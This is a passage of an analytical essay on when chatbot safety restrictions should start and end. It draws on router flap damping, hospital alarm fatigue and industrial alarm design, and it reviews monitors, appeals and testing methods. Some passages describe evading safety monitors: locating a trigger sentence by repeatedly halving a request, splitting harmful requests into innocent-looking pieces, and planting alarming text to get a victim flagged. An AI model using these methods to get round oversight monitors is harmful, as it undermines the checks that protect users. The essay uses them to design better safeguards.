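| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% | 21 minutes |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% | 45 minutes |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% | 60 minutes |

The last column is calculated from the formula, with the half-life and the lower threshold unchanged. RIPE gives somewhat higher shares of suppressed blocks for the same thresholds, such as 2.1% at 6,000. The old default suppressed 60 times as many address blocks as the highest threshold in the table, but reduced updates only about four times as much.

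Pelsser and colleagues recommended a threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. They considered the default of 2,000 too aggressive but advised manufacturers to keep it, because changing it could break existing networks. RIPE had also worried that a change would surprise operators who relied on the default.

The new settings made suppression much rarer, but they didn't release the routes that were still suppressed any sooner. The release time depends on the peak total and the lower threshold, which stayed at 750. A route that reached 8,000 points would therefore come back at the same time whether the upper threshold was 2,000 or 6,000. Only the short suppressions disappeared. Keeping only the long ones may be fine for a persistently faulty link. A chatbot service that raised its upper threshold to 6,000 would restrict far fewer people by mistake, but its shortest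 restriction would last 45 minutes instead of 21. It could also raise the lower threshold to make shorter restrictions possible again.

### Counting one alarming message many times

A chatbot's monitor can also flag the same message repeatedly, because it may reread the whole conversation on every turn. Suppose each flag adds 1,000 points to Dana's score and Cisco's other settings apply. If the service counts her alarming message once, she stays below the 2,000-point threshold. If the monitor flags that message on ten turns, a minute apart, she passes the threshold on the third flag and finishes with about 8,200 points. The restriction then takes another 52 minutes to lift.

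Several flags are strong evidence only if they are independent. With the hypothetical monitor that catches 80% of people at risk and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, three independent flags would raise the chance that Dana is at risk from 1% to about 98%. Three flags on the same sentence might raise it only to 14%, the same as a single flag.

A restriction can also cause new flags, as the routers' releases did. If the careful model asks Dana about suicide and she answers honestly, her answer may set off the monitor again. When a Claude user switches back from the fallback model, the classifiers may flag the old message again. A service that counted either new flag as a second violation would repeat the routers' mistake.

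Mao and colleagues proposed that routers ignore the run of steadily worse routes that typically follows a failure. Zhang and colleagues proposed labelling each update with the event that caused it, which would suit chatbots well. The service could record which message caused a flag and add points only when the user wrote something new that raised the risk.

The monitor would still need to read the old message for context, and that message could help keep the current restriction in force without adding points every turn.

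### Chatbot monitors that remember earlier turns

Two recent systems carry risk over from one turn of a conversation to the next, but their designs cover when to start a restriction in much more detail than when to end it.

*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) uses a decaying score to stop AI agents from helping users manipulate other people, for instance in online dating. On each turn, a language model checks for signs of manipulation. Grooming someone for money adds 5 points, isolating them from friends adds 3, and a safe refusal by the chatbot subtracts 4. The previous total is reduced to 85% of its value before the new turn's score is added, so the effect of any one turn's score halves in just over four turns. HRGuard gives a fixed refusal if one turn scores at least 5, if the total reaches 6, or if it detects certain severe signs.

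The running total is meant to catch slow manipulation. If every turn scores 2, the total goes 2, 3.7, 5.1, 6.4, and HRGuard intervenes on the fourth turn, when the total passes 6, though no single turn came close to 5. If only 70% of the total carried over each turn, it would still be below 6 after five turns. With no decay, it would reach 6 on the third.

Yet when Tan and colleagues varied the share of the running total carried over between 70% and 100%, along with the two thresholds, the results for manipulative users didn't change. With Llama 3.2, HRGuard intervened in 49.5% of all conversations at every setting. Half of the test conversations were manipulative, so it caught nearly all of them. The manipulative turns had a median score of about 13 to 15, so a single turn was usually enough to trigger an intervention. A version without the running total intervened just as often. The experiment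 therefore can't show which decay rate is best, or even whether keeping a running total helps.

Once HRGuard intervenes, it stays active for the rest of the conversation, no matter how far the score decays.

This matters most for the other half of the 1,000 synthetic conversations, which imitated people seeking help because someone was manipulating them. In the main tests, the researchers told HRGuard which users these were and it let them through, but a real service wouldn't know. When HRGuard had to treat everyone alike, it wrongly blocked 7.6% of these users with Llama 3.2 and 5.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a real service, those it blocked would have lost the chatbot's help for the rest of the conversation because they had described what someone else was doing to them.

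In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) address a wider problem they call conversational risk accumulation, in which messages that seem acceptable individually become harmful together. Their monitor tracks how far a conversation has moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed and whether it is refusing less often. A small neural network combines these signals with a few others, such as reply length, into a risk score for the whole session.

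They trained it on conversations built from templates and reworded by a language model. Each harmful type had harmless counterparts of the same length on similar topics. On new conversations of the same types, the version they recommend scored a harmful conversation above a harmless one 92% of the time. It did about as well, at 93%, on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats. When they left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on that type, the average fell to 65%. When the omitted type was harmful requests split into innocent-looking pieces, the result was 26%, which is worse than guessing.

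Even if a monitor ranks conversations well, the service has to choose a threshold for restricting them. With a threshold of 0.476, the recommended version flagged every ordinary conversation in a sample, and with 0.492 it flagged none. A monitor that depends so heavily on a difference of 0.016 would be a risky basis for a lasting penalty. Mishra and colleagues also report that it caught 90% of harmful test conversations at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one. Raising a threshold can't catch more conversations in the same test, so the 90% is probably the target they set on other data. Another version, with a threshold chosen on synthetic conversations, caught only 21% of the attacks written by people.

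Once a conversation passes the threshold, they recommend increasingly strict responses. The service first asks what the user intends, then adds steps such as confirmations, then switches to a more cautious model, and finally ends the session if the risk persists. Their only guidance on lifting restrictions is a remark, in a passage about evasive users, that a system should require "sustained low risk before clearing". They don't specify how low the risk should be or for how long.

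Their signals would also need changes before a service could use them to decide when to lift a restriction. In a simpler version that took a weighted average of the three main signals, ordinary chats usually scored higher than attacks of the same length, because people change subjects. Dana's move from despair to overtime formulas would also count as drift, so her score could rise as the conversation became more ordinary.

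### Escalation from one chat to the whole account

A score for one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. Someone who splits a harmful project across ten chats might stay below the threshold in all of them, which is a good reason to keep some record on the account. OpenAI plans to pause accounts after several ended chats, and Anthropic applies stricter filters to repeat violators.

Suppose a service restricts any account with at least three flagged conversations out of twenty. If a user asks for malware in five of the twenty and the monitor catches 80% of such conversations, the service will restrict that user at least 94% of the time. Memory across chats works well here because the user still reaches the threshold if the monitor misses one or two of the five.

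Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. If these errors fell at random, 7.5% of harmless users would have three or more false flags. But the errors would probably be concentrated among certain people. A nurse may ask about lethal doses because of her job, and a security researcher may ask about malware. Someone with a long illness may often mention wanting to die without being in any new danger.

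Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 41% of conversations for the one harmless user in ten whose work or illness resembles the trigger, and 1% for everyone else. The average error rate is still 5%, but the service would restrict 99.7% of the people in that first group and only 0.1% of the others. The nurse would be more likely to face a restriction than the person asking for malware, and a company that checked only the average wouldn't notice.

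Decay doesn't solve this if the false alarms continue. With one flag a week and a half-life of two weeks, the total eventually varies between about 2.4 and 3.4 times the points for a single flag. Under Cisco's thresholds, the restriction would start in the third week and never end. Suicidal thoughts can last for years, so some users could be restricted for just as long.

People other than the user can also add to the total. Pelsser and colleagues warn that an attacker can fake instability to make routers suppress a victim's route. Similarly, if a chatbot's monitor reads uploaded files and search results, someone could plant alarming text where the victim's chatbot is likely to find it.

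Repeated triggers should lengthen a restriction only when they come from separate events, and the kind of restriction should depend on the danger. If someone asks for malware again after each of three restrictions, that is fair evidence of persistence, so a longer limit on hacking questions is reasonable. If someone is in distress, repeated triggers may mean they still need care. The conversation could be kept on the more careful model for longer, but pausing the account would punish the person for being ill.

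Villamizar and colleagues make a similar distinction for routers, allowing milder settings if suppressing a route would leave no other way to reach the destination. Users can still get help from a fallback model, but may not be able to during an account pause.

The nurse's third flag could prompt a human review before any restriction. Villamizar and colleagues ask network operators to clear a penalty by hand when someone gives them "credible assurance" that the fault is gone. A reviewer who saw that the nurse's questions came from her job could clear her points in the same way. The service would also have to record the reason, or her next twenty conversations would probably trigger another review.

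## How do frequent alarms and interruptions affect people?

A nurse whose questions about lethal doses keep triggering the monitor needs a reviewer to read her case carefully. Reviewers may stop reading carefully if nearly every case is a false alarm. Hospital staff call this problem alarm fatigue, a weaker or slower response after many alarms that needed no action.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that was reported in the news in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

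### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in a San Francisco hospital's five adult intensive care units during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. About 85% were silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or roughly one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of heart rhythm problem and found that 88.8% were false. That figure doesn't cover other alarms, such as those for blood pressure or loose sensors. Many of the true alarms didn't matter much either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

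The alarms for the most dangerous heart rhythms latched, meaning they kept sounding until a clinician silenced them. This makes sense for a cardiac arrest, but a patient brushing their teeth could also set one off, and it would sound until somebody had time to come and stop it.

### Slower responses after more alarms

The best-known evidence that false alarms slow nurses down is *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), which is based on 210 hours of video of 40 patients and their 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Bonafide and colleagues counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, only 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward were actionable.

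The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window, and counted how many non-actionable alarms the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours. These are the response times from their statistical model, in minutes:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
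|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

Response times roughly tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The difference between the lowest group and each of the others was statistically significant, but the difference between the upper two was not.

Alarm fatigue is one explanation. Another is that the nurses were busier when alarms were frequent. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. The nurses may also have had a good reason to finish another task first if they had checked the same child several times and found a loose sensor each time. Whatever the reason, the next alarm gets a slower response, which matters if it is real. But so few alarms required a rescue that the study couldn't show whether slower responses harmed anyone.

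A larger follow-up, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), found similar figures. The mean response time was over ten minutes, and less than 1% of alarms were actionable.

Nurses report that frequent alarms wear them down. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies. In one, 75% of nurses thought alarms increased their physical exhaustion, and in another, 93% said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. These are opinions from questionnaires, so they show that nurses find alarms a burden but not how much alarms worsen the care they give.

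### Waiting before sounding an alarm

Many alarms stop by themselves within seconds, so a simple remedy is to delay the sound briefly. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) summarises a study by Görges and colleagues that estimated how much this would help. An observer sat in a randomly chosen intensive care room for about nine hours on each of 24 days and logged 1,214 alarms, about six an hour. Staff acted on 23% of the alarms within five minutes. For 41%, a clinician was in the room but did not act in that time, or someone silenced the alarm from the nursing station. Nobody came for the remaining 36%.

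The median alarm lasted 17 seconds. From the recorded durations, Görges and colleagues calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the alarms that led to no action, and a 19-second delay would have removed 67%. Adding software that recognised routine care, such as washing a patient, would have brought the total reduction to 71%. Most of the reduction would therefore have come from the delay, which is also easier to build than the software.

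These are calculations from past alarms, not results from patients whose alarms were delayed. Pierson suggests that delaying other alarms might be safe if those for a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded immediately.

### How factories treat chattering alarms

Chemical plants and refineries have the same problem, and their engineers have developed standard remedies. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly in a short time, much like a flapping restriction. According to Musa's *Why should I use an alarm deadband*, repeating alarms may make up around half of all alarms at a typical plant. The International Society of Automation (ISA) mentions reports of more than 100,000 chattering alarms in a day.

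The industry's name for hysteresis is deadband. ISA-18.2, ISA's standard for managing alarms, requires control systems to offer one. According to Musa, EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, recommends starting values such as 5% of the measuring range for flow and 1% for temperature. Engineers then adjust these values to the noise in each signal.

ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) treats delay times as part of the same basic design. There are two kinds:

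- **On-delay:** the alarm sounds only if the problem has lasted for a set time.
- **Off-delay:** the alarm sounds immediately, but clears only after the problem has been gone for a set time.

An off-delay turns a string of short alarms into one long one. Hexagon's *SHUT UP! Fixing Chattering and Fleeting Alarms* compares the two delays using thousands of past activations of one alarm:

| Delay | Activations removed by an on-delay | Activations removed by an off-delay |
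|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 77.7% | 19.7% |
| 15 seconds | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| 30 seconds | 96.5% | 64.1% |
| 60 seconds | 98.5% | 72.2% |

Hexagon sells software for this analysis, and using a single problem alarm as the example makes the results look better. The table still shows that the benefit of a longer delay shrinks quickly. Lengthening an on-delay from 30 to 60 seconds removes only another 2% of activations, but delays every real alarm by another 30 seconds. Hexagon advises great care with on-delays longer than 30 seconds to a minute, even for low-priority alarms.

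Delaying an alarm doesn't fix what triggers it. Hexagon describes a control room where the sensor for the loss-of-air-pressure alarm sat just above the exit door, so the alarm went off whenever someone left. A 20-second on-delay would have prevented this, but the proper fix was to move the sensor.

A chatbot service could use both kinds of delay, but an on-delay would be much longer than in a hospital. If the monitor had to flag two of Dana's messages before anything happened, the second flag might come half an hour after the first, or never, because many conversations are short. So it seems better to bring in the careful model at the first flag and delay only the alert to a human reviewer. If she said she had taken an overdose, that alert should go out immediately, as a hospital alarm would for a stopped heart.

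An off-delay suits the restriction itself, and a rule that requires several clean turns before release already works like one.

Factories also have a remedy for neglected alarms. The OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes a timer that marks an acknowledged alarm as unacknowledged again if the problem lasts too long. A chatbot service could likewise mark a case as unreviewed again if a reviewer opens it but doesn't finish, so that Dana's restriction doesn't continue just because someone's shift ended.

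### Did fewer alarms help patients?

Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms, but there is little evidence that this makes patients safer. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies from 2021 to 2025. In one, adjusting the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% cut alarms that required no action by up to 43%. In another, tailoring the limits to each patient increased the total number of alarms. The studies rarely measured what happened to patients.

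*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 13 publications. Some programmes made units quieter, but the evidence didn't show that quieter units were consistently safer for patients or better for staff.

The strongest trial concerns a different type of alarm, which sounds when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomised 18 hospital wards in Melbourne to reduce these alarms or stop using them. The wards changed at different times, so each also supplied data from before its change. Hospital managers and clinicians had decided beforehand that an increase of 2 falls per 1,000 patient-days would be too large.

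Neither reducing the alarms nor trying to eliminate them lowered the rate of falls. On wards that reduced the alarms, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 patient-days, and the upper confidence limit was just under 2, so the reduction narrowly passed the test. On wards that tried to eliminate the alarms, the estimated increase was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, which leaves open whether elimination is safe.

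Staff often didn't follow the plan. Wards in the reduced group met their target in only 22 of 45 monthly checks, and those in the elimination group in 29 of 45. The conditions were therefore more alike than intended, which made it easier to find no harm. The result gives only modest support for cutting alarms, and less for removing them altogether.

Reminders can speed up responses to alarms, as can reducing the number of alarms. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, response times fell by about 15% to 23% among nurses who used a reminder tool but did not improve in the comparison group. Researchers still disagree about how to measure alarm fatigue, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, and haven't established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

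### Reviewers, parents and users

The hospital evidence applies best to a chatbot company's human reviewers. Like the nurses, they get mostly false alarms and must decide which ones need action. With the hypothetical monitor from the first section, 14% of flagged conversations involve someone at risk, close to the 12.9% of alarms that were actionable in the intensive care unit in Bonafide's study. When far fewer users are at risk, the share can fall below 1%, as on the hospital ward.

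The comparison between nurses and reviewers is imperfect. A nurse can look at the patient through a window, while a reviewer has only text. Bonafide and colleagues also counted alarms from the same patient, so a nurse could learn that a particular child's sensor was loose. A reviewer who sees a different user each time can learn only that flags are usually wrong, which is a worse reason to rush the next review.

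A service can protect reviewers by sending them fewer and better cases, as the four-hour deadline for Dana's restriction would. But this delays review for people who really are in danger, so it works only if the careful model supports them in the meantime.

Parents and trusted contacts don't face a steady stream of alarms. Dana's sister, for example, might get one alert in a year. But she has no training, no colleagues to ask and probably no transcript. With the hypothetical monitor, 86% of first alerts would be false if the service sent them without further checks. A frightened relative might rush over, call the police or search Dana's room, and Dana might decide never to tell a chatbot anything again. After several false alerts, the sister may also ignore a real one. That would be a form of alarm fatigue, though the hospital studies can't show how many alerts it would take.

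These drawbacks suggest that a relative should hear about a case only after a reviewer has read it, or when the message describes immediate danger. The relative also needs to know how sure the service is. "Dana may be going through a difficult time" and "Dana wrote that she has taken an overdose" call for different reactions.

Dana's position is closer to a hospital patient's than to that of an operator answering an alarm. In the Melbourne trial, patients on wards that eliminated the alarms reported that their sleep was disturbed less, a benefit unrelated to how quickly anyone answers alarms. Similarly, a false alarm can interrupt Dana's work or make her feel watched even if every reviewer is alert.

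The one exception is when the service shows her a warning every time the monitor flags something, because then she does have to respond to alarms. After the tenth warning about a harmless spreadsheet, she may dismiss the eleventh without reading it and miss the crisis line number it contains.

### What users have objected to

OpenAI's safety router drew a clear public reaction in September 2025. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reports that many paying users complained on Reddit that ChatGPT was moving them to a more conservative model when a conversation became sensitive. They couldn't turn the feature off or clearly tell when a switch had happened. One user wrote of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

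These complaints are anecdotes. People who were content with the router, or didn't notice it, had no reason to post, so the threads can't show what share of users objected. The threads also can't show whether the router helped anyone in distress.

Some users wanted to know when the model changed, and some wanted to choose the model themselves. Turley replied that the switching was temporary and happened message by message, which answered neither objection. A visible notice would satisfy the first group, but it might annoy the second even more, since they would see every switch they couldn't prevent.

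A router that decides separately for each message also makes notices harder to design. If Dana's score hovers around the threshold, she could see notices that the model has changed and then changed back several times in ten minutes. With an off-delay, she would see one notice when the model changes and one when it changes back.

### Fewer false alarms in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with a very sensitive monitor, which at first blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users. It argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months, because Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon.

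On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules that define which biology questions are dangerous, asked experts to comment on them, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms or lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, even when a scientist has a good reason to ask them.

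The 85% is a reduction in all biology fallbacks, so we can't tell from it how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but the announcement doesn't give the share it missed before or after the change. That share matters as well as the 85%, because a classifier could get the same reduction by missing more dangerous requests.

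Even so, Anthropic's fix is probably the most useful kind for users, because it aims to prevent false alarms. A fallback in Claude's apps can outlast the question that caused it, so one false alarm over a cholesterol result could also weaken the answers to later questions about a tax form. Preventing the false alarm avoids the fallback entirely, while a shorter timer would only end it sooner.

### How much to tell the user

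A notice that a restriction is on would help users. Dana would know why the tone had changed. A scientist would know that a weaker model had done her calculation and might check it again. Someone the monitor had flagged by mistake could rephrase the question or report the error, instead of wondering whether the chatbot had broken.

The main argument against detailed notices is that they help people get around the monitor. Suppose a user pastes in a 16-sentence request, and one sentence triggers the fallback. If the notice quotes that sentence, the user can rewrite it immediately. If the notice doesn't identify the sentence, the user can still find it in four tries by repeatedly removing half the text and checking whether the notice returns.

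Hiding the detail only slightly slows someone determined to misuse the service. The monitor may respond to a combination of several sentences, which would make the trigger harder to find. A service could watch for a run of nearly identical messages, but a student trying to work out why the monitor flagged her homework might produce the same pattern.

Users can notice a restriction even when the chatbot doesn't tell them about it. ChatGPT's users worked out that OpenAI was switching models, even though it was unclear when each switch happened. An attentive person trying to misuse a chatbot can probably do the same, while an ordinary user may trust a worse answer. Unannounced restrictions would then do the most harm to ordinary users, who were never their target.

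A reasonable compromise is to tell the user that a restriction is on, what it covers and what still works, but not the exact words or score that triggered it. The message can usually name the category too, since telling someone who has just asked about a virus that "this question touches on biology" reveals little.

The notice needs more care when the category is suicide. Telling Dana she has been "flagged for self-harm risk" could feel like an accusation, or make her feel rejected, as scripted disclaimers can. It might be enough to tell her that a model that takes more time over difficult subjects is answering for now, and that it can still help with her spreadsheet.

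### Whether to state when it ends

A stated end time helps people plan. If developers know that access will return in seven days, they can tell customers or arrange a substitute. Otherwise, they may waste the week writing to support.

A restriction that ends when the evidence changes has no exact end time to announce, and announcing the test for ending it could make that test unreliable. If the notice told Dana that two calm messages would bring back the usual model, she could write them whatever state she was in, much as a misuser can stay quiet for a week until a restriction ends.

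The service can avoid this by announcing the latest time for a review without disclosing the test. Dana would know that someone will review the restriction by 3 p.m. unless it ends sooner. A person trying to outwait the monitor would learn very little from that, since the review may extend the restriction.

### What appeals can correct

Anthropic's figures give some idea of how often users contest a restriction, though they cover bans rather than temporary limits. According to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals (about 3.6% of bans) and overturned about 1,700 bans (about 3.3% of appeals).

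The 1,700 reversals include only people who appealed and won, so they don't show that nearly all the bans were right. If people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 47,000 mistaken bans. That is probably too high, because people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but some of them surely gave up or opened an account elsewhere. The totals also don't separate safety bans from Anthropic's bans for other reasons, such as coming from an unsupported country.

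Reviewing appeals can cause alarm fatigue too. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in six months, about 280 a day, and reviewers overturned one ban for roughly every 30 appeals. A reviewer who has just rejected 29 in a row may read the next one less carefully, and it could be the nurse's appeal. Giving some appeals to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision would show whether this was happening.

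Quick replies to appeals matter more for temporary restrictions than for bans. Anthropic has an appeal form for banned users, a button to request a review of a paused organisation and an email address for people who think a warning was wrong, but its help page says replies are taking longer than normal. A reply after two days is still useful to someone who has permanently lost an account, but by then a 24-hour pause has already ended.

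Short restrictions therefore need a faster remedy than a written appeal. Claude's apps already let users switch back themselves. This would work less well for Dana, because the person most eager to leave the careful model may be the one who needs it. For her, a button marked "this is a mistake" could bring the human review forward while the restriction stays in place.

If the button appeared at once, many of the 495 wrongly flagged users in every 10,000 conversations might press it, and the 80 people at risk would wait behind them for a reviewer. Most of those 495 would get the usual model back within a few turns anyway, so the service could offer the button only after, say, six turns, as an on-delay for appeals. By then, the novelist with the murder scene would be one of the few people who still needed it. But a user can't end an account pause by carrying on the conversation, so the first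 notice of a pause should explain how to contest it.

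## How can the settings be chosen and tested?

The rule suggested for Dana needs several numbers, including two thresholds, a count of calm turns and a deadline for review, and the values given so far are only illustrative. A service could choose better ones by trying different rules on many conversations and counting the errors. But it first has to decide which errors to count, and its own logs are poorly suited to counting them.

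### Four measures

Four measures cover most of what can go wrong with the timing of a restriction:

- **Missed turns:** the user is at risk, but the restriction is off.
- **Needless turns:** the user is not at risk, but the restriction is on.
- **Switches:** the number of times the restriction goes on or off.
- **Release time:** the number of turns from the user's recovery to the end of the restriction.

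A service needs all four because it can easily improve one while making another worse. For example, a restriction that starts with the first message and never ends produces no missed turns and only one switch, and a service that never restricts anyone has no needless turns.

In a single conversation, release time and the number of needless turns are often equal. Across all users they differ, because needless turns include those of people the monitor flagged by mistake, who have nothing to recover from. If someone leaves while the restriction is on, the service can record only a minimum release time.

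Every measure except the number of switches also depends on knowing when the user was at risk, and experts can disagree about that. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked six experts whether they accepted the definitions of five levels of suicide risk. Only four accepted the definition of "early signs", the level between no risk and suicidal thoughts. People probably pass through that level as they recover, so the exact turn at which a user recovered will often be debatable.

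### Four rules on one conversation

In this invented conversation, Dana is at risk from turn 3 to turn 15:

| Turns | Dana's state | Monitor's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Not at risk | 0.20, 0.30 |
| 3–15 | At risk | 0.72, 0.65, 0.74, 0.66, 0.71, 0.55, 0.45, 0.62, 0.48, 0.38, 0.35, 0.73, 0.50 |
| 16–20 | Recovered | 0.36, 0.30, 0.28, 0.25, 0.20 |

The next table compares four rules. Each rule acts on the score of Dana's latest message before the chatbot answers it.

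| Rule | Turns restricted | Missed | Needless | Switches | Release time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On above 0.70, otherwise off | 3, 5, 7, 14 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| On above 0.70, off below 0.40 | 3–11, 14–15 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| On above 0.70, off after five turns | 3–7, 14–18 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| On above 0.70, off after three scores in a row below 0.40 | 3–17 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The single threshold misses most of the dangerous period because Dana's score keeps dipping. The pair of thresholds fails only on turns 12 and 13, when she sounds calm but is still at risk. The timeout runs out on turn 8 because later flags don't renew it, and its second run continues after she has recovered. The last rule stays on through the two calm turns because it needs three to release. If the release took effect one turn later, after the third low score, the rule would restrict 3 turns needlessly instead of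 2.

### How the ranking can reverse

The three-score rule looks best here, but it would do worst if the same 20 scores came from the novelist with the murder scene, who was never at risk. There would then be no missed turns under any rule, and every restricted turn would be needless. The single threshold would have 4 needless turns, the timeout 10, the pair of thresholds 11 and the three-score rule 15, which is the reverse of their order by missed turns in Dana's conversation.

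A service therefore has to decide how much worse a missed turn is than a needless one. In the first section's example, the monitor wrongly flagged about six people for each person at risk. If all six had conversations like the novelist's, the single threshold would do the least harm as long as a missed turn was less than about 6 times as bad as a needless one. Between about 6 and 13 times, the pair of thresholds would be best, and above that the three-score rule. (Real false alarms would vary much more, and many would involve only one high score.)

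A timeout of exactly 13 turns would also beat all four rules on Dana's conversation, but only because it matches the length of her crisis. It would start on turn 3 and end as she recovered, with no missed turns, no needless turns and only two switches. A service that tries hundreds of settings on a small set of conversations will find some that do well by luck. It should choose the settings on one group of users, test them on another, and repeat the test when it changes the chatbot or the monitor.

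### The three-score rule with a deadline

Here is the last rule with a maximum duration and human review added:

```
restricted = false

for each new user message:
    score = monitor(message)
    if not restricted and score > 0.70:
        restricted = true
        low_scores = 0
        deadline = now + 4 hours
    else if restricted:
        if score < 0.40:
            low_scores = low_scores + 1
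        else:
            low_scores = 0
        if low_scores == 3:
            restricted = false

when restricted and now >= deadline:
    ask a person to review the conversation
    if the reviewer lifts the restriction:
        restricted = false
    if the reviewer keeps or narrows it:
        deadline = the reviewer's new deadline
        record the reason
```

In the code, a new trigger after a release sets a new deadline, so someone whose restriction kept ending and restarting every three hours would never get a review. The service could fix this by keeping the first deadline if the next trigger comes within, say, a day.

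### Why old logs give the wrong answer

The easiest way to compare rules is to run them on recorded conversations. Suppose the service recorded Dana's conversation while using the five-turn timeout and now wants to know how the three-score rule would have done. Up to turn 7, the two rules do the same thing, so the replay is accurate. On turn 8, the timeout brings back the usual model, while the three-score rule would have kept the careful one. From turn 9 on, Dana's recorded messages are replies to the usual model, which she wouldn't have been talking to under the three-score rule.

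*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter. The benchmark tests whether models keep track of a user's changing requirements. In one scenario, a beginner's inventory spreadsheet slowly grows into a system for a whole company. A simulated user normally reacts to each of the model's replies, but the researchers also gave models messages it had written to a different model.

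They swapped the messages in scenarios that one model had passed and the other had failed. When the failing model received the messages written for the passing one, it passed 45.8% of the time. In the opposite direction, 54.2% of passes became failures. When models received messages from their own earlier conversations, only 3.6% of results changed. The rates would presumably be lower for scenarios on which the models had agreed, and the benchmark doesn't concern safety. Even so, reusing messages from another model's conversation can clearly affect a test's result.

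OpenAI has had better results with a more modest kind of replay. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write only the next reply. They drew on about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Using conversations from an older model caused less error than differences between the test software and the real product did. Without those differences, the predictions for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

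This supports replaying one turn, for instance to check whether the careful model would have answered Dana's overtime question well. It provides little evidence about how long restrictions should last, because the method stops before the user can react. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the worst results of lifting a restriction early may be rarer than that.

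### People who leave the data

Logs also don't show what happens to people after they leave a conversation. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used chatbots in a mental health crisis, quotes one who grew frustrated because the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline. They didn't call, and went to sleep. A log would show only that the conversation stopped, as it would if the person had felt better, called a friend or attempted suicide.

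The restriction itself can cause these gaps. According to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), users who get the same word-for-word refusal turn after turn either escalate or stop interacting. If a strict rule drives away the most upset users, the ones who remain will look calmer, and the rule will seem to work.

Suppose a rule restricts 100 people at risk, 30 of them leave early, and 63 of the other 70 recover during the conversation. The recovery rate is 90% among those who stayed, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 63%, if nobody who left recovered, to 93%, if they all did. A service should report that range unless it can find out what happened to the people who left.

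Statisticians call a related problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would miss the trial or commit another crime only if a judge releases them, so the records can't show how the detained defendants would have behaved. A chatbot service likewise learns what happens after a release only for the people it releases, who are those who seemed safest under its current rule. Chatbot restrictions also change how people behave, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this harder case, in which a scoring rule both affects behavior and determines whose outcomes are observed.

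### Simulated users

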